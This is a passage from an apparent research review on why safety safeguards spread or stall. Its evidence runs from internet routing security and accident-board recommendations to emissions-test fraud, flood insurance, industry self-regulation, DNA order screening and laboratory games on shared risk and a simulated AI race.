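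The burdens and benefits of RPKI fall on different parties. Publishing a record takes mostly staff time, and it protects the publisher only if other networks check it. A network that checks records protects its own customers, but only against false claims to addresses that have a published record. A lone adopter therefore gains about as little as it would from DNSSEC. Mistakes do damage here too. Kentik, a network monitoring company, describes how an error in North Korea's records cut off the whole of the country's small internet.

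RPKI probably overtook DNSSEC because a few large organisations can act for many small ones. RPKI coverage in China rose from 4 to 81 per cent after the national registry began publishing records for the main internet providers. When a big carrier rejects false routes, it also shields the smaller networks that depend on it. IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* reports that Sparkle, one of the largest carriers, started rejecting false routes in February 2026, joining Deutsche Telekom and others. Gorman's *Routing Security Update* (2026) credits education and the requirements of service providers for the recent growth.

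The gain to a lone adopter therefore does not reliably predict, by itself, how fast a safeguard spreads. HTTPS still covered less than half of page loads after 20 years, even though it benefited sites that adopted it alone. RPKI now covers most routes despite offering lone adopters very little. Both spread faster once a few companies or registries could make the choice for everyone else or make it awkward to refuse. Hardly anyone has such influence over .com names. Competition between websites seems to have had little effect on adoption.

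### Accident investigators' recommendations

The NTSB, the safety board that pressed for train control, has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. They cover many kinds of safeguard, and the Board tracks each one until it closes the file. It closes a file as "acceptable" if the recipient did what the Board asked or something the Board considered as good.

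About four in five NTSB safety recommendations are closed as acceptable. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives 80.5 per cent for 1988 and 82.2 per cent for 2008, and in 2019 the NTSB still put the average above 80 per cent. The rate is probably so steady because it is calculated from a running total. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* records 113 recommendations closed as acceptable that year and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90 per cent. The Board's website has lower counts for the same year, 67 and 9, which give a rate of 88 per cent.

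Counting only closed recommendations overstates compliance, because the hardest ones stay open. At the end of 2025, federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard had 197 open recommendations to which the Board considered their response unacceptable. They had acceptably completed only 36 during the year. Tracking every recommendation issued in a given period gives a fairer measure. Of the 187 aviation recommendations the Board made from 2015 to 2019, recipients had acceptably completed 80, or 43 per cent, by January 2025. The Board had closed 29 as unacceptable, and 69 were still open. The other nine had lapsed or been reconsidered.

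Recommendations that succeed also take years to carry out. News21, a student reporting project, worked with the Center for Public Integrity to measure how long recipients took. The average rose from just over three years in 2000 to 5.4 years in 2010. This measure understates the delay because it leaves out the quarter of recommendations that were still pending or that the Board had replaced or given up on.

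Cost is a common reason for refusing. Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, in *Up in the Air*, examined aviation recommendations since 2000 and found that nearly 25 per cent of those to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ended with an unacceptable response or been replaced by a newer recommendation after another crash. The word "cost" appeared in the correspondence on 90 of the recommendations with an unacceptable response. The FAA must show that the benefits of a major rule justify its costs, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), according to its *Status Definitions*, does no formal studies of costs and benefits. Some refusals may therefore be correct, but others look less justified after later accidents. The NTSB has been asking since 2016 for flight data recorders on charter and air taxi flights, and at least 19 people have died in later accidents that led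 it to repeat its concerns.

A disaster does not guarantee a quick response either. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. A year later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued 50 recommendations (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). The Air Current, an aviation publication, describes some of the FAA's replies in May 2026 as vague, and the agency promised an update on all of them by the end of May 2027.

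The Board's record does not imply that four in five proposed AI safeguards will get built. The Board makes recommendations after an investigation, usually of an accident, so nobody needs to be persuaded that the danger is real. Its investigators are independent and have legal powers to collect evidence. Recipients may refuse a recommendation, but the FAA notes that they must formally respond and explain what they are doing and why. Most proposed AI safeguards address accidents that have not happened yet, and they often come from people whom no company has to answer.

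Many of the Board's recommendations are also small. After a seaplane crash killed ten people in 2022, the manufacturer changed its maintenance manual to tell mechanics to replace a lock ring instead of reusing it. An acceptance rate gives that change the same weight as positive train control, which took half a century. A proposal to pause the training of powerful AI models is much more like train control than the lock ring change, and the acceptance rate for large, expensive recommendations is probably well below 80 per cent.

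### How fast AI has spread

AI has spread much faster than any of the car features. Automatic emergency braking took 17 years to reach 28 per cent of American vehicles. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. By late 2026 more than a billion people, about one in eight, were using AI.

The comparison is a little unfair, because trying a chatbot is free and a car costs tens of thousands of dollars. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between having a tool and reorganising work around it also applies. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts as a user but could easily stop tomorrow.

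Fast diffusion also matters less when one company can change the product for everybody. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a safeguard for every user at once, much as Google could change Chrome. HTTPS went from under half of page loads to nearly all of them in about five years, on a web that already had billions of users. Downloadable models are more like cars already on the road, except that they never wear out. A safeguard for those models would have to be in place before release or depend on thousands of separate users choosing to keep it.

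### What adoption counts miss

A table of adoption counts a feature that works badly the same as one that works well. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) cites 2022 research which found that automatic emergency braking prevented 27 per cent of pedestrian crashes but worked less well at night. Night performance has improved since, though it still varies a lot between models. Only three of the first ten small SUVs did well in a tougher test introduced in 2024. By the following February, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles did well, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025).

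A safeguard can do harm. Early American airbags inflated with great force, partly because the rules required them to protect an unbelted adult man. They killed nearly 300 people in minor crashes, many of them children. Most fraudulent websites now use HTTPS, so a visitor can have an encrypted connection to a site run by a thief.

A safeguard's measured spread can depend on what is counted. Driver airbags were standard on 23 per cent of car models in 1990 but on only 1 per cent of the vehicles on the road, because they started on models that sold in small numbers. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) shows 23 per cent more routing records than a year earlier, but only 10 per cent more IPv4 addresses covered. The records also don't show how many networks check them, so researchers such as Chung (2026), in *RoVista+*, have to measure that separately. The checks cover only who may announce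 an address, and Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right* (2026) describes several kinds of attack that get past them.

Low adoption can mean that a safeguard has become less necessary. In 2023, only 7 per cent of American vehicles had headlights that turn with the steering wheel, and the share of new models that included them as standard had fallen for several years. The Highway Loss Data Institute suggests that ordinary headlights had become good enough.

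The largest gap in these measurements is safeguards that nobody finished designing. The car figures begin with the first sale, so they omit devices that were proposed but never sold. If the airbag rule had failed for good in 1981, the figures might have shown no trace of it. Internet surveys likewise measure only protections that engineers have already standardised, so both kinds of count leave out safeguards that failed in the first two stages.

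## Statistical studies of competition, visible harm and voluntary pledges

Adoption counts show how quickly a safeguard spreads but rarely why. To isolate a cause, researchers need to compare many similar firms, places or households that differ mainly in one respect, such as the number of rivals nearby or a recent flood. Economists and political scientists have found cases that allow this comparison in vehicle testing, airlines, elections, flood insurance and chemical plants.

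### Lenient vehicle inspections

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test, and private garages do the testing. The driver wants the car to pass, while everyone who breathes the air wants an honest result. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can attract customers by being lenient but not by charging less.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates for cars of the same model, age and mileage in the same area. About 93 per cent of cars passed. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, so about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. Garages had a reason to be lenient, because drivers whose cars failed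 were 11 per cent less likely to return the next year, and the garages lost their repair work too.

Stations with many neighbours might differ in other ways, so the researchers also looked at cars and stations for which competition should matter more, and at others for which it should matter less.

| Group | Change in pass rate per extra rival, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
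| Cars from 2001 onwards | About 0 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | About 0 |
| Stations that test only their owner's fleet | −0.82 |

The most useful result is that competition raised the pass rate only for older cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, but the car's computer then needs time on the road to finish checking itself. The rules let older cars pass with two unfinished checks and newer cars with only one, which made cheating on newer cars harder. This modest change to the test seems to have removed nearly all of competition's effect.

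New stations were the most responsive to rivals, perhaps because they were desperate for customers. Forty per cent of the stations that opened during the study closed within a year. Owners of luxury cars were less inclined to shop around, so stations had less to gain by pleasing them.

Fleet stations have no customers to lose, so their pass rates shouldn't rise with the number of neighbouring stations. Instead, the rates fell by a lot, which competition cannot explain. Crowded areas probably differ from quiet ones in some way that the comparison missed.

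Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* reports that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. This pattern suggests cheating, but the evidence is indirect because nobody retested the cars.

The effect of one more rival is also small compared with the total amount of fraud. Earlier research, mostly on an older kind of test, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. Competition made a weakly enforced safeguard somewhat weaker, but even a garage with no rivals nearby had reasons to please its customers.

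### Airline profits and accidents

Competition can also affect safety by reducing profits, since an airline that is short of money may spend less on maintenance or training. Rose (1990) tested this in *Profitability and Product Quality*, using data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year, controlling for factors such as the length of its flights.

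Rose found that more profitable airlines had fewer accidents. A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents the next year. For an average airline in the 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The basic estimate is imprecise, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because good managers produce both profits and safety.

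The effect came mainly from the smaller airlines, where the same difference in margin was associated with roughly 15 to 20 per cent fewer accidents. The largest airlines showed no clear effect. Rose suggests this may be because big airlines can raise money more easily or because regulators watch them more closely.

Accidents are so rare that estimates for each size of airline have wide margins of error. Rose therefore also examined less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. Among small and medium-sized airlines, higher profits were again strongly linked to fewer incidents. For large airlines, however, higher profits went with more reported incidents, which could reflect more honest reporting.

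The 1978 deregulation of US airlines is a more direct test of competition than low profits are, because it let airlines compete much more freely on fares and routes. Rose's data show no rise in accident risk afterwards. Safety rules stayed in force, so airlines competing on price still had to satisfy the same safety regulator.

Later evidence partly conflicts with Rose's. An analysis by Evans of 105 airlines from 1970 to 1987 produced nearly the same estimate as Rose's. But BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. It found that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than usual. For every 10 per cent that an airline's performance differed from its profit goal, in either direction, its chance of an accident was 7 per cent lower.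 Accidents were most likely near the goal, perhaps because a small saving on safety could then decide whether the airline met it.

Both findings could be right, because Rose looked at how profitable an airline was and Madsen looked at how close it was to its own target. Madsen's result counts against the simple idea that the airline in the deepest trouble takes the biggest risks, which one might expect from the race models, where the team that is behind takes more risks.

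### When customers want the safeguard

Airlines rarely compete openly on safety, according to Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, and the differences between mainstream airlines are small. Passengers presumably care more about surviving a flight than about almost anything else an airline offers. Savage blames market failures for the lack of competition. One obvious problem is that passengers cannot tell a well-maintained aircraft from a neglected one.

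Car buyers can look up crash-test results, and competition for good ratings may explain why results improved quickly after the tougher braking test of 2024. However, the cars tested later included different kinds of vehicle, and there was no comparison group of unrated cars.

Hospitals in England provide a better comparison. From 2006, patients could use information on quality to choose where to have planned treatment, and the government fixed the prices. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper found in *Death by Market Power* (2013) that death rates then fell more in areas where hospitals faced more competition. One of their main measures was deaths after heart attacks. Heart attack patients seldom choose their hospital, so if competition was the cause, it must have improved how hospitals were run in general.

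English hospitals and New York garages both competed at fixed prices. Competition seems to have led the hospitals to provide better care, which patients wanted, and the garages to test vehicles less accurately, which drivers wanted. Predicting whether a firm will neglect a safeguard therefore requires knowing whether its customers gain or lose when the safeguard works, as well as how many rivals it has.

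### Do voters reward preparation?

Politicians face a similar problem if voters notice a rescue but not a flood that was prevented. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) measured how the vote for the president's party changed as federal disaster spending in a county changed, after allowing for national swings. It covered nearly all American counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

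Spending on disaster relief won votes for the president's party. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes. Over the period studied, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

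Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth:

- A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending cost about $6.7 million.
- It went with 0.105 per cent less disaster damage in the following election cycle.
- Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million.
- That is $7.37 for each dollar spent.

Flood defences last for more than one election cycle, but they wear out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. Healy and Malhotra estimate a total return of about $15 per dollar spent, after allowing for both.

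People often quote the $15 without its uncertainty. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on damage implies a first-cycle return of about $1.60 to $13. The $15 is also an average over past projects, and the next project would probably be worth less if officials had already chosen the best ones. Even the bottom of the range suggests that the money was well spent.

Some of Healy and Malhotra's results don't fit the obvious explanation that voters are short-sighted. The estimated effect of relief on votes was about the same whether they counted only the last year's spending before an election or all three years'. Even preparedness projects that began and ended within one president's term won no votes, so the problem wasn't simply that a later president got the credit. Relief won votes when it went straight to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but had no detectable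 effect when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent said the government should give prevention priority over relief, and 20 per cent said the reverse. Prevention stayed well ahead after people considered arguments for both sides. Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as others.

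Surveys overstate how readily people support prevention, because the question tells them about a choice they might never have noticed. The sample was also not random, and the first survey took place during the Covid pandemic. The ballot measures are stronger evidence because they involved real votes.

The two studies can be reconciled if voters want prevention but fail to reward it because they don't know which politicians provided it. Politicians then underestimate how much voters care about prevention. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically believe that the public cares more about help after a disaster. If this is right, making preparation more visible would do more good than persuading voters that it matters.

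### How long people remember a flood

A focusing event should help a safeguard by making a danger vivid. Flood insurance is a good way to measure how long that effect lasts, because American homeowners decide every year whether to keep it. The government sets the price, which hardly changes after a flood. Flood maps are public, and most places have decades of records, so one more flood gives people little information they couldn't already have had.

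In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) tracked flood insurance policies across the United States for 18 years and examined 643 floods serious enough for a presidential disaster declaration. After a flood, the number of insured households in the affected communities rose by up to 9 per cent, then declined steadily. After nine years, the effect was no longer detectable.

Communities that had no flood but shared a local television market with one that did also increased their insurance, by about a third as much as the flooded community, and the increase lasted six years. Within a television market, the increase did not depend on distance from the flood. It also did not depend on whether the two communities had similar histories of flooding, although a similar history would have made the flood more relevant. People seem to have responded more to the news coverage itself than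 to any information it gave about their own risk.

Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke found the same pattern in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households*, but the effect faded sooner. Insurance adoption rose by 7 per cent in the year after a flood disaster, and the effect was gone after five years. It faded faster in states away from the Atlantic and Gulf coasts and was much larger when there had also been a flood the year before.

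Gallagher's data cannot show whether people forgot the flood or were replaced by newcomers who had not experienced it. Insurance take-up fell faster in places with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers were part of the reason. Insurance purchases are also only a rough measure of fear, and insurance pays for damage without preventing it. Still, it is a problem that take-up returns to such a low level. Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Flood Underinsurance*, estimate that 80 per cent of American households at risk of flooding have too little cover.

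A disaster therefore seems to increase uptake of a precaution for five to nine years when people have to keep renewing it themselves. Suppose a flood adds nine insured households to a community that had 100, and this gain shrinks evenly to nothing over nine years. The flood produces about 40 extra household-years of insurance. If all nine households kept their policies, they would reach the same total in four and a half years and keep adding to it. This is why Gallagher suggests policies that last several years or renew automatically.

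The same reasoning applies to safeguards that need a law. Congress passed the steamboat and train control laws within weeks of disasters, and the laws stayed in force long after public attention faded. If somebody has a bill ready, attention only has to last until the vote. But a disaster may not produce the right bill. In Healy and Malhotra's data, counties with more damage received more relief but no detectable increase in preparedness spending.

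Safeguards that depend on continued practice are likely to lapse as memories of a disaster fade, as flood insurance often does, whereas a law stays in force until it is repealed. For example, a ship's owner buys lifeboats once, but the crew has to drill with them every week, even ten years after the last sinking.

### Responsible Care

Chemical companies had a focusing event in 1984, when a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's American trade association started Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety that its members promised to follow. Lenox (2004) writes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the program aimed to repair the industry's reputation.

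A shared reputation gives companies a motive to police one another, but Lenox lists several ways a voluntary programme can fail. Free riders can stay out and still benefit from the industry's better reputation. The worst polluters may be the most eager to join, because they have the most to gain from looking respectable. Companies may also make less effort once they are members.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with the rest of the industry. The industry was getting cleaner, but members were improving more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Responsible Care at that time had no explicit penalties for members that ignored its codes, and King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard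 to sustain without such penalties.

Companies choose whether to join, which weakens any such comparison. If companies with the hardest pollution problems joined, they might have improved slowly under any programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that influenced a firm's decision to join but should not affect pollution at a particular plant, such as the characteristics of the firm's other plants. These factors, called instrumental variables, make it possible to compare plants whose owners joined for reasons unrelated to how dirty the plant was.

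The correction made Responsible Care look worse, with membership raising a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. The size of the estimate depends heavily on the method, since some of the researchers' earlier estimates were only 7 to 9 per cent and others showed no clear difference. The method also assumes that a firm's other plants do not influence the plant being studied, which is doubtful if the same managers run them all. It is therefore safer to conclude that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution than that it increased it.

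The programme seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents, probably by more than half. A likely reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. Pledges may be more useful for organising precautions that companies already have a reason to take than for making them protect outsiders.

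By 2002 the trade association was replacing the old codes with a new management system and had added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member needed certification by an independent auditor.

Several parts of the programme changed within a few years, so the auditors can't be credited with every improvement that followed. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* partly addresses this problem by comparing accidents at member and non-member facilities before and after 2005, using data on 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010. The comparison removes industry-wide trends, such as better equipment, but it can't separate certification from the other changes that affected only members. The New York garages also showed that an audit doesn't guarantee honesty, and an auditor who depends on a company for repeat business has much the same reason to be lenient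 as they did.

### Inspections by rivals' engineers

American nuclear operators set up a much stricter system when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every operator joined, because another accident at any plant might have shut them all down.

INPO's inspection teams include engineers from other companies' plants and visit each site about every two years. INPO grades the plants and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, but does not publish them. A bad grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of peers and costs the company money, because the industry's mutual insurer, which requires INPO membership, considers the grades when setting premiums.

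Even this system sometimes needed help from the government. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the federal regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top managers soon left.

Emergency shutdowns at American nuclear plants became much rarer in the decades after INPO began. INPO's contribution is impossible to measure well because there were no non-members to compare with and federal rules became stricter at the same time. The case for peer inspection is therefore plausible but unproven. Unlike Responsible Care at first, INPO has inspectors who understand the work, and companies face consequences for ignoring them.

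### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order for laboratories could unknowingly sell part of a dangerous virus. The expected safeguard is screening, in which the company compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Leading makers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and promised to screen. Its members have estimated that they account for about 80 per cent of the world market.

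This partial adoption protects less than the percentage suggests, because a customer refused by one company can try another. Screening takes staff time and delays orders, so a company that skips it can charge less and deliver faster. Most customers have harmless purposes and gain nothing directly from screening. In these respects, it is more like the emissions test than the crash test.

A screening system may also fail. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that they had ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies as a test, and that 36 of the companies shipped them.

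At the start of 2026, the United States had no law requiring every seller of synthetic DNA to screen orders. A 2024 White House framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that did. NIH used the same kind of pressure in 1976, when it made its recombinant DNA rules a condition of grants. In May 2025 a presidential order told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain's 2024 screening guidance is voluntary.

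### Markets with a handful of firms

Most of these studies cover hundreds or thousands of firms, whereas only a few companies build large airliners or train the most capable AI models. The evidence from New York suggests that competition can do harm even when there are few competitors. The first rival near a garage had about three times the effect of an average one, and the effect kept growing, more slowly, until there were five or six rivals. Bennett and colleagues also cite research by Becker and Milbourn on credit-rating agencies, which charge borrowers for judging how likely they are to repay. Competition from a third big agency weakened this safeguard by making ratings more generous, even though all three firms had valuable reputations.

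The evidence from airlines suggests the opposite. Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents at the largest airlines, which may have had more money and received more attention from inspectors. A regulator can examine five firms far more thoroughly than 11,000 garages. A few firms can also watch one another closely, as nuclear operators do, and each knows that an accident at one could ruin the others.

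Prediction is also harder when there are few firms. An average over thousands of garages is informative even if many owners are unusually honest or crooked. With five firms, one reckless chief executive can matter more than the number of rivals, and no statistical study can estimate that effect in advance.

Taken together, the studies suggest that competition tends to weaken a safeguard when customers would rather do without it and cheating is easy, but can strengthen one that customers want and can see. Promises without penalties have a poor record of preventing harm to outsiders. None of the studies measured a danger that had not yet caused a disaster, though people must decide whether to build many anticipated safeguards before any disaster has happened.

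## Laboratory experiments on shared risk and near misses

In a laboratory, researchers can present people with a possible future disaster and observe whether they pay to prevent it. They can also change one condition at a time, which historians cannot do. Steamboat owners in the 1830s, for example, had fierce rivals, weak laws and a muddled theory of explosions all at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the rivalry. An experimenter can randomly assign some groups a 90 per cent risk and others a 10 per cent risk while keeping the other rules the same. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the level of risk is the cause. However, the disaster is artificial, and participants can lose at most a few dozen euros.

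### Paying to avert a shared loss

Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the standard experiment on shared danger in 2008, using groups of six students who each received €40. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the rules and reports a partial rerun ten years later. In each of ten rounds, a player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and the group had to collect €120 by the end. If it did, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost that money too, with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent depending on the version.

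If all six players pay €2 a round, the group reaches the target exactly and each player keeps €20. If nobody pays, chance determines whether each player keeps €40 or nothing.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Each player keeps if all pay their share | Each player keeps on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
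| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at a 10 per cent risk were sensible, because the precaution cost more than it was worth. American railways made the same argument about train control. At 50 per cent, the players gained nothing on average by paying. Only the failures at 90 per cent need explaining, because those groups could have been five times better off than if nobody had paid.

The likely explanation is distrust. A player who expects the others to pay their share does best by paying too, since holding back €20 would bring a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. But if the others are going to fall short, whatever the player puts in is wasted. Talking seems to help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that players in a later version of the game did better when they could tell one another how they felt about the group's prospects,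 although this did not sway the real free riders.

Every player in this experiment knew the size of the danger from the start, unlike any shipowner or chemist in the case histories. Groups took more precautions when the danger was greater, but half of them still failed to avert a danger that everyone could see.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Many real dangers have a threshold beyond which things go badly wrong, but nobody knows exactly where it is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much this uncertainty matters with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, divided into 40 groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips, the first ten costing €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group.

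In the simplest version, a group that contributed fewer than 150 chips suffered a catastrophe that cost each member €15. In the second, the threshold was still 150 chips, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the loss was €15, but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel determined it after everyone had contributed. The fourth combined both uncertainties. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

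Groups that knew the threshold averted catastrophe 18 times out of 20, while all 20 groups that did not know it failed. Sixteen of those 20 contributed too little to have any chance of success. The other four reduced the probability of catastrophe only to between 80 and 93 per cent, and then lost on the spin of a wheel.

The reason lies in what one expensive chip is worth to the player who buys it.

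- With a known threshold of 150, suppose each player is due to give 15 chips. A player who holds one back saves €1 but loses the €0.05 return and tips the whole group into a €15 loss. Holding back is a terrible idea.
- With a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 return. The chip costs €1, so the buyer loses €0.80.

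Each chip was worth €0.20 to each of the ten players, or €2 in total, twice its price. If everyone had bought all 20 chips, each player would have finished with €30, counting €20 that the researchers had set aside for them. In a group that contributed nothing, each player would have finished with €16.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not lower contributions. Groups facing a loss of €10 to €20 contributed 155.5 chips on average, slightly more than groups facing a known loss of €15. So it may not be enough for everybody to agree that a harm would be dreadful. It also has to be clear how much precaution will prevent it. In 1925 nobody could have said how much lead in the air was too much, so a company could always suppose that selling a little less made no difference.

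When players knew the threshold, 98 per cent of them contributed at least what they had pledged, and the two failures each came from one person who gave far less. When the threshold was unknown, players proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more, but 82 per cent of them in one version and 75 per cent in the other contributed less than they had pledged. Differences in honesty are unlikely to explain this, since the students came from the same university. Their incentives did differ, because players gained money by keeping their pledges when the threshold was known and lost money by keeping them when it was unknown.

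In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed when uncertainty about the threshold was small and fail when it was large, and their experiments confirmed this. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, the change should come when the possible thresholds span about 16 chips. At that point, contributing a chip lowers the expected loss by about €0.95 and returns €0.05, which together just cover its price. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

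### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, suspected that near misses reassure people, even though they should serve as a warning without the harm of a disaster. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space project whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the successful one, and rated the manager whose mission failed clearly lower.

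In their other studies, Dillon and Tinsley asked people to make the decision themselves. Their online supplement describes one study in which everybody saw the same data on failures, and some people also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. It also shows a computer exercise in which students planned a vehicle's daily operations, earned payoffs and could look up estimates of wheel damage. People who knew about near misses were more willing to choose the riskier option.

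Feeling safer after a near miss may be reasonable. Suppose a driver thinks a storm is equally likely to have a 10 per cent or a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the vehicle, an average risk of 25 per cent. Surviving one storm makes the lower figure more likely, and the average falls to 22 per cent. A near miss is therefore weak evidence of safety. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but concluded that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the odds. If so, giving them better statistics would do little to correct the mistake.

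The effect of a near miss depends on how people see it. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened can have the opposite effect. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, likewise writes that a close call may make people more or less likely to prepare, and cites a study of two hurricanes in 1996. The researchers found no sign that people in South Carolina ignored warnings about the second hurricane because the first had spared the state.

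Evidence from flood insurance is less encouraging. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from the 1970s in which people who had escaped flood damage by luck became more likely to let their policies lapse. An actual flood raises the number of insured households for several years, so near misses and disasters seem to have opposite effects on insurance coverage.

This means that an accident without victims may be worse for the visibility of harm than no accident. The NASA staff could see everything that had gone wrong in the story and still rated the manager a success. Tinsley adds that near misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters. That is probably true, but it covers only cases that ended in disaster, so it does not show how often a near miss leads to something worse.

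### A simulated AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* put people in direct competition, unlike the games above, which had no winner. Its analysis covers 338 people recruited online, 44 per cent of them from South Africa, who played in pairs as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half and brought a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round, so nobody knew when it would stop. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level.

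A winner could still lose everything. The chance of this setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, reaching a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent if it had done so in every round. A winner that chose Unsafe in a third of rounds faced a third of the maximum. The table shows a player's expected points, calculated from these rules, for a race of nine rounds, the average length.

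| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 |

A single Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize from a careful rival, and it carries only a 10 per cent risk even at the highest setting. This may be why people often chose Unsafe at every level of risk. At the 60 and 90 per cent settings, two players who always choose Unsafe do far worse than two careful ones. At the 10 per cent setting they do slightly better, so that version posed little dilemma.

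The researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance, failed. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The more striking results came from looking through the data afterwards, so they need to be replicated.

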